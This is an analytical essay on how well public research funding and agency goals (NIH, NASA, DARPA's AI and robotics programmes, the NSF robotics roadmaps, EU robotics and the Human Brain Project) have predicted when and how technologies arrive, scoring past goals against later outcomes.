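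The evidence on NASA's wider effects is mixed. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a gain of about 0.2% even when they used only changes in NASA's budget, while Kantor and Whalley found no long-term productivity gains from the space race. This may be partly because Kantor and Whalley looked only at manufacturing and stopped in 1992, and the NASA gains in the other study came later than those from other agencies.

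### More researchers for each gain

These estimates average over decades, and the same money may buy less progress now than it once did. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) divided the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they found research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher halved about every 13 years.

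The main dispute is over whether to measure productivity growth in percentages or in absolute amounts. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, some of the decline in research productivity appears only because Bloom and his co-authors expected steady percentage growth. The choice of measure matters a great deal for chips. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a 2010s chip meant adding billions, so the number added per researcher rose enormously. For the whole economy, though, the decline remains even when growth is measured in absolute amounts, because 23 times as many researchers adding the same total each year would each add far less.

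Public research can earn a high return even if each percentage gain in productivity takes more research than it used to. A 0.1% rise in productivity is worth many times more dollars in today's economy than in that of 1950, so it can repay a much larger research bill. A forecaster therefore has reason to expect slower percentage progress from a flat budget, but can't assume that doubling the budget would double progress. The NIH result, in which 10% more money produced roughly 4% more patents, also suggests that output grows less than in proportion to funding.

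### How long the money takes

Two government studies in the 1960s tried to measure the time between research and its use, and they are famous for reaching opposite conclusions about basic research. In one of them, the Department of Defense wanted to know what its research had contributed to its weapons. Teams of specialists compared 20 weapon systems with their predecessors and traced each improvement to the work behind it, going back as far as 1945. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) lists 710 of these contributions. The project classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science, and it traced only 0.3% to basic research with no particular use in view.

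The NSF answered with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a method of studying molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. TRACES follows some of the research back to the 1850s. About 70% of the key events it identifies were research with no practical mission, and this kind of research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

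Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Hindsight left out anything older than 1945 and anything that the old and new weapons had in common, so its design excluded most basic science. It also counted the transistor as one event, like any minor improvement. TRACES covered only five innovations and was commissioned by a funder of basic research. The two studies roughly agree on timing, however. Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a known problem took about nine years to reach weapons development, and that some research without such an aim took 20 years or more.

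Hindsight also shows that research may not be finished when development starts. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events came after development had begun, and for the Minuteman II missile about 60% did. At least three projects, including Lance, had gone ahead on mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed.

Both studies are open to survivorship bias because they began with technologies that had worked. NIH data show how much that can matter. If a citation counts as a link, the NIH's coverage is high. More than 40% of the drugs that US regulators approved between 1988 and 2005 cite an NIH-funded paper, according to earlier work that Azoulay and colleagues describe. But its hit rate is low, since even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research that a patent on an approved drug cites.

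Patents come sooner than drugs, but the wait varies widely by period and field. Within ten years, patents had cited papers from 20% of the grants made in 1980–1985. For grants made in 1991–1995, the share was on course to reach almost 40%. Either research was reaching companies faster or companies had begun to patent at an earlier stage. After about 15 years, patents had cited research from over 60% of the grants on allergy and infectious disease, but from only 20% of those on mental health.

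Daim, Monalisa and colleagues (2007), in *Time lag assessment between research funding and output in emerging technologies*, measured the lag for one area of nanotechnology. Conference papers appeared almost at once, journal articles after two to three years and patents after five to six. But they had only ten years of data, from 1997 to 2006, during a boom when funding, papers and patents were all growing. Rising curves are easy to line up by shifting one of them a few years, and ten years of data can't reveal a fifteen-year lag.

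Fieldhouse and Mertens have more than seventy years of data, and they start the clock when Congress votes the money. After a rise in civilian research budgets, they found this sequence:

| What rises | When, after the vote |
|---|---|
| Research spending | Little change for 18 months; peak after about 6 years |
| Number of researchers | 3 to 8 years |
| New books on technology | 3 to 8 years |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | 7 to 13 years |
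| New doctorates in science and engineering | From 7 or 8 years; peak after about 10 |
| Business productivity | 8 to 15 years |

Part of the apparent research lag is the time agencies take to spend the money. Forecasting from a budget vote gives several more years of lead time than forecasting from the grants, but a later Congress may reverse the increase. In these data, civilian spending had usually fallen back below its old path after about 10 to 12 years.

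### Which technology results

Even a good estimate of the average effect is little help in predicting what will be invented. If an area of diabetes research received an unexpected $10 million, the estimates of Azoulay and colleagues imply that companies would take out about 1.4 more patents that mainly concern diabetes and 2.2 more that mainly concern other diseases. (They estimated these figures separately, so they don't add up to the estimated total of 2.7.) More than half of the new patents would therefore mainly concern other diseases, and the funding record doesn't show which ones. For example, a cancer institute might fund research on how cells divide in frog embryos, which can also help people who study how tissue regrows. The average patent with a link to NIH research drew on work from seven institutes.

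The results for energy grants are similar. Many of the spillovers that Myers and Lanahan measured were in technologies far from those the Department of Energy meant to support. An earlier draft of their paper reported that producing a patent in a chosen technology costs much more than producing a patent of any kind.

Extra funding predicts a drug on sale even less well than it predicts a patent. The extra $10 million leads to about 0.054 patents on approved drugs. Each approved drug has about eight patents, so if all eight contribute equally, the money yields 0.007 drugs, or roughly one for every $1.5 billion. The chance of a new drug rises by less than one percentage point, and the drug may well treat something other than diabetes. A forecaster also can't safely scale up these numbers to predict the result of a billion-dollar crash programme. They come from small, unplanned changes in funding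 for areas that received $41 million on average, whereas a crash programme concentrates its money on one goal that its managers chose in advance.

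## What became of DARPA's robotics and AI programmes?

Every year DARPA sends Congress a budget request that describes its research programmes and their aims. Researchers can take all the programmes in one field from old requests and check which goals have since been met, which is a fairer test than a list of famous inventions. Meeting the goals can take a long time, as it did for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993.

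### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the whole field and thought it foolish to name products beforehand, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay only for products with dates attached. Cooper won, according to a history by the Good Science Project, and the plan promised an assistant for fighter pilots, software for managing battles and a self-driving land vehicle. The goals were therefore chosen partly to win funding, which makes them weaker evidence of what researchers expected to achieve.

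For speech, the plan called for real-time understanding of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place. By 1986 the research company BBN had a system with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words, and by 1987 Carnegie Mellon University had one that recognised 1,000 words in real time with an accuracy above 90%. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling software that took dictation at normal speaking speed with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words, using statistical methods that DARPA's researchers had helped to develop. That software only transcribed speech, and software that acted on ordinary spoken requests did not reach a mass market until Apple's Siri in 2011, 28 years after the plan.

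DARPA told Congress that the armed services might one day send the land vehicle across a minefield to scout. This would require it to recognise landmarks and obstacles in changing surroundings, which was the plan's main goal for computer vision. The test vehicle followed roads near Denver, and in 1987 it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km an hour. DARPA gave up on the vehicle soon afterwards. No vehicle finished a long desert course by itself until DARPA's Grand Challenge race in 2005.

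The Pilot's Associate looked like the safest of the three. The Air Force wanted it and largely ran it. DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million to Lockheed, and each firm agreed to cover half the cost of the work. The firms hoped this would give them an advantage in bidding for the next fighter aircraft, so their investment did not show confidence in the technology. In a simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but the planners had expected that and were counting on faster computers. They had identified computing power and speech recognition as the main technical risks. Both improved roughly as they had hoped, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would not produce a usable system.

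The initiative's best-known success was a scheduling program called DART, which the US military used to move people and equipment to the Gulf in 1990–91. Officials have claimed that DART's savings repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over 30 years.

Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that the people who ran the initiative disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. DARPA commissioned the history but then withdrew its support. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

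### Twenty-seven programmes chosen by rule

The sample below was chosen by rule to avoid relying on what veterans remember. It comes from DARPA's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2005 Budget Estimates* (2004) and *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2010 Budget Estimates* (2009). It includes every research programme on the budget sheets for language translation and for machine learning and reasoning, except one on computer networks, plus the ground-robot programmes on the land-warfare sheets. Some of these 27 programmes continued the work of others, so the table has 23 goals.

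The costs are in millions of dollars and cover only the three years shown in each request, so most programmes cost more in total. "Shared" means that DARPA gave a single figure for several programmes. GALE and PAL also received part of the shared sums in the earlier request. The last column gives the highest level of arrival by December 2026 and whether the technology reached it by the programme's own method. These are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

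| Programme | Cost | Goal | Result under DARPA | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, then TRANSTAC | 25.5 shared, then 30.3 | Handheld two-way speech translation for soldiers | Field tests in Afghanistan and Iraq | Wide use, other method |
| Symphony | 25.5 shared | Spoken dialogue with computers, for example during aircraft repairs | Not on the 2010 sheets | Wide use, other method |
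| TIDES | 126.0 shared | Find, summarise and translate foreign news and documents | Work passed to GALE | Wide use, other method |
| EARS | 126.0 shared | Cut errors in transcribed speech from about 50% of words to 5–10% | About 10% for news, 15% for phone calls | Wide use, other method |
| GALE | 133.3 | Transcribe, translate and summarise foreign speech and text without human experts | Parts used by military and intelligence centres | Wide use, other method |
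| MADCAT | 36.8 | Turn captured Arabic documents into readable English in the field | Prototypes | Wide use, other method |
| RATS | 12.9 | Pick out speech, speakers and key words in heavy noise | Prototypes | Sold, other method |
| PAL | 87.7 | An assistant that learns a commander's habits and takes over routine work | Prototypes; Siri spun off | Wide use, other method |
| DISCERN | 83.4 shared | An automatic record of what a soldier has experienced, for use in reports | Not on the 2010 sheets | Sold, other method |
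| Cognitive C4ISR | 83.4 shared | Software that suggests courses of action to commanders | Not on the 2010 sheets | Sold, other method |
| Knowledge-Based Systems | 29.7 | Give commanders quick access to background knowledge, stored as formal logic | Not on the 2010 sheets | Wide use, other method |
| Advisable Systems | 20.1 | Take instructions in plain English and turn them into a working plan | Not on the 2010 sheets | Wide use, other method |
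| Real-World Learning, then Foundational Learning | 25.6 shared, then 38.8 | Apply lessons from one task to new ones | Worked in limited tests | Wide use, other method |
| Neuromorphic Learning | 25.6 shared | Networks of simple elements that work out their own rules | Not on the 2010 sheets | Wide use, similar method |
| Integrated Learning | 52.2 | Learn complex planning work by watching an expert | Learned air and medical planning in tests | Demonstrated, other method |
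| Bootstrapped Learning | 24.4 | Learn new tasks from lessons and examples, without programmers | Learned short sets of lessons | Wide use, other method |
| Machine Reading | 22.6 | Read ordinary text and reason about its content | Early prototype answered narrow questions | Wide use, other method |
| Biomimetic Computing | 7.3 | A "Conscious Artifact": a simulated brain in a robot | No such machine | Not arrived |
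| Tactical Mobile Robotics | 0.1 (final year) | Small, partly autonomous robots for cities and dangerous places | Prototypes passed to the military | Wide use, own method |
| PerceptOR, UGCV and UPI | 200.9 shared | Crewless combat vehicles that drive themselves off road | Crusher, a prototype vehicle | Demonstrated, other method |
| Learning Locomotion and Navigation | 25.6 shared | Robots that learn to cross rough ground | Small laboratory robots ran over uneven ground | Sold, similar method |
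| Robust Robotics | 42.1 | Robots that move through crowds and handle objects unaided | Work continued in later programmes | Demonstrated, other method |
| Small Combat Vehicle | 6.0 | A 5–10 ton vehicle with one crew member and the firepower of a much larger one | Studies | Demonstrated, other method |

By December 2026, 14 of the 23 goals were in wide use and another 4 were on sale. That 78% hit rate is far higher than those of biomedical grants. But in 15 of those 18 cases the technology arrived by a different method, nearly always neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, speech or images.

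EARS is the clearest case because it had a numerical target. When the programme ended in the mid-2000s, the best systems still got roughly 15% of the words wrong in English telephone conversations. Researchers at IBM and Microsoft used neural networks to bring the error rate on a standard set of phone calls below 10% in 2015 and 2016.

PAL aimed to build an assistant that improved by learning from its user. SRI International, which led PAL's largest project, spun off the company that made Siri. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the following year. Siri would appear on any list of DARPA's successes, but the early version did little such learning. Language models are now the assistants closest to PAL's goal.

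Two of the cheaper programmes came closest to describing the technology that eventually arrived. Advisable Systems was meant to let a soldier give a computer instructions in ordinary English, discuss unclear points with it and then watch it behave as if someone had programmed it for the task. AI agents now work in much this way. Neuromorphic Learning proposed networks that would "self-organize into a functional system, developing the rules themselves". Both names were missing from the corresponding sheets in 2009, a few years before neural networks that learn their own rules came into wide use and more than a decade before AI agents did. A forecaster who concluded from their disappearance that the technologies would fail too would have been wrong.

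### Did DARPA's choices carry any information?

A hit rate of 78% means little without a base rate, and no one has a list of the AI goals that DARPA could have funded in 2004 but didn't. Such goals include writing software from a description, drawing pictures on request and proving new mathematical theorems, none of which appears in either group of sheets. AI now does all three, thanks to the same general advance that met most of DARPA's language goals. If nearly all the unfunded goals were met too, DARPA's lift within the field was close to 1.

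Two of the five robot technologies DARPA aimed for are on sale or in wide use, compared with 16 of the 18 language and learning technologies. Tactical Mobile Robotics helped produce the PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers used to search caves in Afghanistan and later to inspect bombs in Iraq, mostly by remote control. Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle of about six tons, drove itself across country in tests, but the Army never bought it, and the large Army modernisation programme it was meant to serve ended in 2009. Crewless ground vehicles are now common in the war in Ukraine, but people drive most of them remotely. The funding figures did not predict this difference between the fields, since both had substantial budgets.

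The hit rate also depends heavily on the deadline. If a forecaster in 2004 had given each goal in that year's request five years, the usual upper limit for a DARPA programme, perhaps two would have been met in time. Soldiers were already using PackBots, and in 2009 a start-up began selling Jibbigo, a phone app for two-way speech translation. Most of the other language and learning goals took ten to twenty years.

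Whether a goal counts as met also depends on how literally one reads it. In its 2010 request, DARPA promised that GALE would "eliminate the need for translation and subject matter experts". A report by BBN Technologies, which led one of the GALE teams, describes the objective less ambitiously, as transcribing and translating foreign languages and distilling the results into accurate information for the military. Software now does that every day, but governments still employ translators, so the goal as DARPA worded it has not been fully met.

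The rule misses some well-known programmes because DARPA funded them under other headings. One developed the LS3, a four-legged robot that carried soldiers' loads. The Marines tested it and shelved it in 2015, partly because its engine was too noisy. Another, SyNAPSE, produced an IBM chip in 2014 with a million artificial neurons, but there was never a large market for the chip. A wider rule would also have added successes such as DAML, a language for describing the content of web pages to computers, which is listed on an adjoining sheet in the 2005 request and fed into an official web standard in 2004. Counting these programmes would change the totals slightly but would not supply the missing base rate.

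### Budget plans that did not hold

A forecaster could also watch whether DARPA's spending on a field was rising or falling. The plans for several years ahead that DARPA used to include in its budget requests were a poor guide even to its own later spending. In 2004 DARPA expected its language budget to fall from $57.2 million that year to $40.8 million in 2009. By May 2009 the estimate for that year was $75.0 million, at a time when the United States was fighting two wars in which its soldiers needed to understand Arabic, Dari and Pashto.

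The plans for the budget line that funded most of the learning programmes were wrong in the other direction. In its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006), DARPA planned steady growth. The later figures come from the 2010 request and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010).

| Fiscal year | Planned in 2006 ($ million) | Later figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 227.6 | 157.9 (actual) |
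| 2009 | 235.0 | 122.8 (actual) |
| 2010 | 247.5 | 144.2 (estimate) |
| 2011 | 246.2 | 90.1 (request) |

Part of the fall in 2011 came from relabelling. DARPA requested $44.7 million for a new line called Machine Intelligence, which included Machine Reading, according to DARPA's *Machine Intelligence*. Even with that money added, the request was 45% below the 2006 plan. A forecaster who took the cuts as bad news for AI would have become pessimistic just before the decade in which most of these goals began to be met.

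### Can anyone tell in advance which programmes will transition?

DARPA tests its technologies carefully while a programme is running, but it has been much less careful about recording what happens afterwards. For Machine Reading, it paid one company $13 million over five years just to build the framework for evaluating the other participants' systems, according to Defense Industry Daily.

The Government Accountability Office (2015), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It found that some technologies had made the transition to military users, but it could not give a reliable rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have overstated a new programme's chances of transition, because the 150 included none that DARPA had stopped early.

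The GAO then studied ten of the programmes, chosen at random, and identified four factors that contributed to successful transition. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began, whereas the other two appeared only later.

Demand and sustained interest could be useful to a forecaster because they are visible so early. But ten cases are very few. If five programmes had succeeded and five had failed, with demand present in four of the successes and two of the failures, a gap at least that large in the same direction would turn up by chance about one time in four, even if demand made no difference. The GAO also looked for these factors after the outcomes were known, and strong demand is easier to see for a technology that somebody has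 since adopted.

The programmes above give mixed support to the two factors, demand and sustained interest. The Pilot's Associate had an eager customer in the Air Force and two companies willing to share the cost, yet it never entered service. The language programmes had both factors, because soldiers needed translation urgently and DARPA had supported speech research since the 1970s, with GALE building on TIDES and EARS, and RATS building on GALE. Some of GALE's technology reached military users while the programme was still running, but wide use came later and by another method. Demand and sustained interest may help predict whether DARPA will hand a technology over, but they are less useful for predicting when it will work well enough for everyone else.

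Better evidence on transition is unlikely to come soon. The GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its transition plans, train its managers in transition and share more technical data from completed programmes. The Department of Defense declined, and the GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

### When a few successes matter most

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that ordinary evaluation suits agencies like DARPA badly. These agencies hope for a few very large successes, which a comparison of average results over a limited number of projects can easily miss. The ARPANET, DARPA's early computer network, led to the internet and may have been worth more than all the agency's other computing research combined. An evaluator whose sample left it out would have badly underestimated the agency's value.

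Suppose that 4% of one agency's programmes lead to a major success, against 2% of another's, and that each runs 100 programmes. The second agency will still have at least as many major successes as the first about one time in four. DARPA completed the GAO's 150 programmes in five years, so it would need more than three years to complete 100. An evaluator might then have to wait another twenty years to see which had succeeded.

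The argument is a good reason not to close an agency because most of its programmes fail, but it is not evidence that the agency chooses well, since an agency that chose at random could make the same argument before its first success. Because major successes are rare, the funding of a single programme is weak evidence that its technology will arrive. If each programme has a 2% chance of a major success, the chance that at least one of 100 will succeed is 87%, but a forecaster who predicts success for any particular one will be wrong 98% of the time.

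Major successes may be rare, but a technology can arrive without the programme that sought it being one. Most of DARPA's language and learning goals were eventually met. The 2004 request was therefore a fairly good guide to whether computers would one day translate speech or follow spoken instructions, but it gave very little indication of which programme would deliver these abilities, by what method or in what decade.

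## What came of the NSF's and the EU's large robotics and brain programmes?

DARPA told Congress what its programmes were for, but seldom by what year they should succeed. American roboticists and European officials published goals with deadlines. Many of those deadlines have now passed, so we can check whether the goals were better forecasts than government funding alone.

### How a roadmap became a budget

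In 2008 the Computing Community Consortium, which the NSF pays to help computer scientists plan their research, began a study of what robots could do for the American economy. Henrik Christensen of the Georgia Institute of Technology led about 140 experts from industry, federal laboratories and universities, who released their roadmap on 21 May 2009. According to the Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), they thought robots could become as common as computers in daily life within a decade. As with DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, the people making the forecast were also asking for money. They warned that the country was falling behind and asked Congress for more funding in the next budget.

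The Computing Community Consortium credits a robotics roadmap with "a key role" in creating the National Robotics Initiative, which the NSF, NASA, the NIH and the Department of Agriculture launched in 2011. The initiative paid for research on "co-robots", meaning robots that work beside people or directly with them.

The initiative's spending is hard to establish. In a talk that year, Christensen (2011) put it at $50–70 million a year. *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016) counted 61 projects in the first year, at over $40 million a year, and then more than 200 projects worth over $150 million in total. That suggests roughly $200 million by 2016, but the latest edition of the roadmap, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024), gives the early budget as more than $100 million a year. The higher figure may include robotics grants that the agencies would have made anyway.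 A forecaster who relied on the initiative's own supporters could have been wrong about its size by a factor of two.

The grants covered sensing, materials, planning and control, and how people and robots interact, with applications in farming, medicine, defence and space. The 2016 review reports that a few projects became start-ups and that companies including BMW, Procter & Gamble and the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical adopted others. The initiative also supported the Robot Operating System, free software that lets laboratories share code. Christensen and his co-authors thought that shared software and cheaper hardware had cut the time to build a complex robot from years to months.

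Most of their other evidence concerns the field's growth. A record of more than 3,000 people attended one of the main robotics conferences in 2015, and universities were hiring more roboticists. This is growth in research activity, which Gracia also measured in biomedicine, and it does not show that any particular robot works. Robotics was also growing worldwide, including in countries that received nothing from the NRI.

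The NRI's central idea, co-robots that work beside people, did not need an American grant to reach the market. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold its first arm designed to work next to people without a safety fence in December 2008, almost three years before the NRI began. By 2016 sales of such arms were growing by 50% a year, compared with 16% for traditional industrial robots. A forecaster who took the NRI as a sign that co-robots were coming would have correctly predicted their wide use, but only after the first ones had been sold.

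The NSF ended the initiative in 2022. According to the 2024 edition, federal agencies now make smaller, largely uncoordinated investments in robotics. Investors began putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots shortly after the closure, so it was as poor a predictor of the field's prospects as DARPA's cuts to machine learning had been.

### Were the roadmap's goals met on time?

The roadmap's best-known goals concern how long it takes to set up a basic assembly operation for a new product, using a standard robot arm and tools. The roboticists wanted this to take under 24 hours by 2014, one eight-hour shift by 2019 and one hour by 2024.

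Whether the roboticists succeeded depends on what counts as an assembly operation. In 2012 Rethink Robotics introduced Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a worker could train by moving its arms through a task. With a robot of that kind, a factory could set up a simple job, such as moving parts from a conveyor to a box, within a day and often within an hour. If such jobs count, the roboticists were early. But for ordinary assembly, the field missed all three deadlines. Most assembly also needs special grippers, devices that feed in the parts, and safety checks, which together still commonly take weeks or months to engineer. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) notes that this engineering typically cost several times as much as the robot, and the 2024 edition still lists making products one at a time among the field's main challenges.

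The 2013 edition sets similar goals for other abilities, due in 2018, 2023 and 2028. The table scores seven of them at the first two deadlines. It leaves out driving, which has its own history, and goals too vague to check, such as a "better understanding" of remote-controlled robots in health care. "Partly" means only part of the goal had been met, or only for easy cases. As with the DARPA goals, the scores are judgements.

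| Ability | Goal for 2018 | Result | Goal for 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Set up a basic operation in 24 hours | Partly: simple tasks | Set it up in one shift | Partly: simple tasks |
| Hands | Simple hands grasp objects reliably | Met: sold | Hands with ten or more joints do limited fine work | Met: demonstrated |
| Vision | 3D vision for workshops making batches | Met: sold | Vision for very small batches, such as wheelchair frames | Partly: sold for some tasks, such as welding |
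| Working near people | Software limits on robots' movements, in broad use | Met: wide use | Robots adapt to people's behaviour without losing performance | Partly: most slow down or stop |
| Homes and services | Laboratory robots move around one floor and fetch a few objects | Met: demonstrated | Reliable work on several floors, using stairs | Partly: stairs, but not reliable work |
| Surgery | Surgeons feel the force and texture of tissue through the robot | Partly: force only | Better results than open surgery | Partly: shorter hospital stays after some operations |
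| Therapy and care | Short conversations in one narrow field | Met: demonstrated | Repeated conversations over a longer period | Met: sold |

Five of the seven goals for 2018 were met, but only two of the seven for 2023. The early goals were easier partly because laboratories had already done much of the work. The 2018 goal for homes, for example, was only for robots in research laboratories to move around safely and do simple fetching. In 2010, Willow Garage's PR2 research robot was already taking drinks out of a refrigerator. A five-year goal of this kind mostly describes what laboratories can already do, so it is fairly safe to predict that researchers will meet it.

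In surgery the delay was easier to measure. TransEnterix had US approval by 2017 for a robot that let surgeons feel force, but few hospitals bought it. Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci robots dominate the market, did not offer force feedback until 2024, six years after the goal's deadline. Surgeons still cannot feel the texture of tissue through these machines.

Roboticists met two of the 2023 goals, both with much help from work outside the initiative. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI showed a robot hand with more than 20 joints turning the faces of a Rubik's cube, although it failed most attempts at the hardest scrambles. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people that went on sale in 2022, met the care goal. It cannot move around a home, but the goal only required conversation.

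One set of goals, for energy use, was never realistic. The roboticists wanted factories by 2028 to use only 10% of the energy they had used in 2010 for the same process. Making steel from iron ore takes far more than a tenth of the energy steelworks use, even in theory, because separating iron from oxygen requires a fixed minimum amount of energy. The target was in the same list as the goals for robot hands, and presumably nobody in the workshop had checked it against the physics.

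### Deadlines that moved

Comparing successive editions also gives a forecaster some evidence that no single edition could. *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly*, a blog post from January 2011, already sets out the setup-time goals of 24 hours, one shift and one hour. The 2013 edition repeats them almost word for word but resets the deadlines, so after four years of work the 24-hour setup was still five years away.

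Forecasts for general-purpose service robots, which would do many jobs in homes and workplaces without supervision, were also pushed back. *The Types of Service Robotics* (2011), a post that draws on a meeting of specialists, puts them 10 to 15 years away. At the time, iRobot had sold about 3 million Roomba vacuum cleaners. By the time the Malaysian foresight organisation myForesight summarised the roadmap, Roomba sales had passed 6 million, and general-purpose robots were still forecast to be 10 to 15 years away. In the 2024 edition, 15 years after the first such forecast, Christensen and his colleagues again expected robots to be as common within a decade as computers are now, though not in the United States under current policy.

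If a technology is listed as ten years away in one edition and still ten years away in the next, either the work has gone more slowly than the specialists expected or the figure was never a real estimate. In both cases, forecasters should discount the next deadline. They would not see this problem in the NRI's budget, because the programme was funded in each of those years.

The first roadmap did not anticipate the largest success in service robotics. According to the 2013 edition, planning and navigation for service robots had advanced since 2009 in major ways "not contemplated" in the original. The first roadmap had concentrated on robots that would find their way through disorderly, unfamiliar places. Companies instead put thousands of robots into warehouses and hospitals, where they could simplify the surroundings and give the machines maps. In a warehouse run by Kiva Systems, robots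 carried whole shelves of goods to workers, who picked out the items. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for about $700 million. Amazon had more than 200,000 mobile robots by 2020 (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021, *A Roadmap for US Robotics*) and a million robots of all kinds by 2025. Kiva had raised its money from private investors, so a forecaster who watched only the NRI would have missed the field's biggest new use.

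The roadmap's other purpose was to make American industry a leader in using robots. According to the 2024 edition, the United States ranked fourth in the world in industrial adoption when the first edition came out and tenth fifteen years later. American factories bought more robots than before, but other countries' purchases grew faster. China bought 52% of the robots sold in one recent year.

Research spending would not have predicted that result. In 2013 the roboticists compared the American effort with three larger programmes abroad. South Korea was spending $100 million a year on robotics research and education, the European Commission had committed $600 million, and Japan planned $350 million over ten years. South Korea became the world's most heavily automated manufacturing country, but the comparison included no figure for China, which became the largest buyer of industrial robots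 that same year. Factories buy robots when wages, production volumes and subsidies make them worthwhile, and can import them, so a country can lead in using robots without having funded the research behind them.

### Europe's 240,000 jobs

In the 2000s the European Commission began to fund robotics and "cognitive systems" (machines that perceive, learn and reason) on a large scale. Under the sixth framework programme, FP6 (2002–2006), it put €8.5 million into RobotCub, which built a child-sized humanoid called iCub for studying how people learn. Laboratories in several countries still use iCub for research, as its designers intended.

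The 2013 American edition puts the Commission's spending on robotics and cognitive systems under FP7 (2007–2013) at $600 million, with another $900 million expected for manufacturing and robotics under Horizon 2020 (2014–2020). The 2016 review gives $1.2 billion for a single Horizon 2020 programme on the factories of the future. These totals overlap, and much of the factory money had little to do with robots, so a forecaster cannot add them up or read them as a steep rise in robotics funding.

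In June 2014 the Commission and euRobotics, an association of robot companies and research institutes, launched a partnership called SPARC. The Commission offered €700 million and the companies said they would invest €2.1 billion. euRobotics' *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap* (2014) set out the research priorities for the first call for proposals. The Commission said that SPARC would create 240,000 jobs in Europe and raise Europe's share of the world robotics market to 42%.

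The forecast of 240,000 jobs can't have been an estimate of what the research would achieve. The Commission's €700 million comes to about €2,900 of public money per job, and even the full €2.8 billion comes to under €12,000, which would not pay one worker for a year in most of western Europe. The forecast makes sense only if officials expected the world market to grow quickly whatever they did, and Europe to keep or increase its share. The Commission did forecast that the market would grow from about €22 billion a year to €60 billion by 2020.

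The market-share target is hard to assess because the result depends on which robots count as European. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought most of KUKA, Germany's best-known robot manufacturer, and in 2025 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB agreed to sell its robot division to SoftBank of Japan. A KUKA arm built in Augsburg is European by production but not by ownership. Europe's share of robot use is clearer. European factories installed about a fifth of the world's new industrial robots in 2014 and about a sixth in 2023, although the number they installed roughly doubled.

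In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found similar problems with the EU's wider AI programmes, which include robotics projects. It criticised the Commission for vague investment targets and weak monitoring of results. Unmeasured targets can still help to win a budget, but forecasters can't use them to judge how far to trust later targets.

### A simulated human brain

The Human Brain Project, one of the two flagships the EU chose in 2013, had the EU's most ambitious target. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, conceived the project and led it at first. Since 2005 he had been building detailed computer models of small pieces of rat brain, and in a 2009 talk he said that it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. The plan was to gather what neuroscientists knew and use it to reconstruct the brain piece by piece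 on supercomputers. Doctors could then use the model to study brain diseases, and engineers could copy its design in new kinds of computer.

Markram's own team provided the best evidence of how far away a simulated human brain was. In 2015 it published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Besides more computing power, a model would need the right connections to behave like a brain, and nobody had measured how most of those neurons connect or how the connections change as a person learns.

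Many neuroscientists had objected from the start, and in July 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the project was too narrow and ran a serious risk of missing its goals. One immediate cause was a plan to drop much of the research on cognition, or how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. Critics said that without this research, modellers could not tell whether their simulation was doing anything right. The signatories threatened a boycott unless the Commission reviewed the project's science and management.

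A mediation committee largely agreed with them. In its March 2015 report, it called for a new management structure, the return of cognitive research, and more realistic public claims. Markram lost his leading role. Katrin Amunts, a German brain anatomist, became scientific director in 2016, and under her the project moved towards building maps, software and shared computing services for other neuroscientists.

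The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. It cost €607 million, of which the EU paid about €406 million. Officials had announced €1 billion, so a forecaster who used that figure would have overestimated the spending by about 65%.

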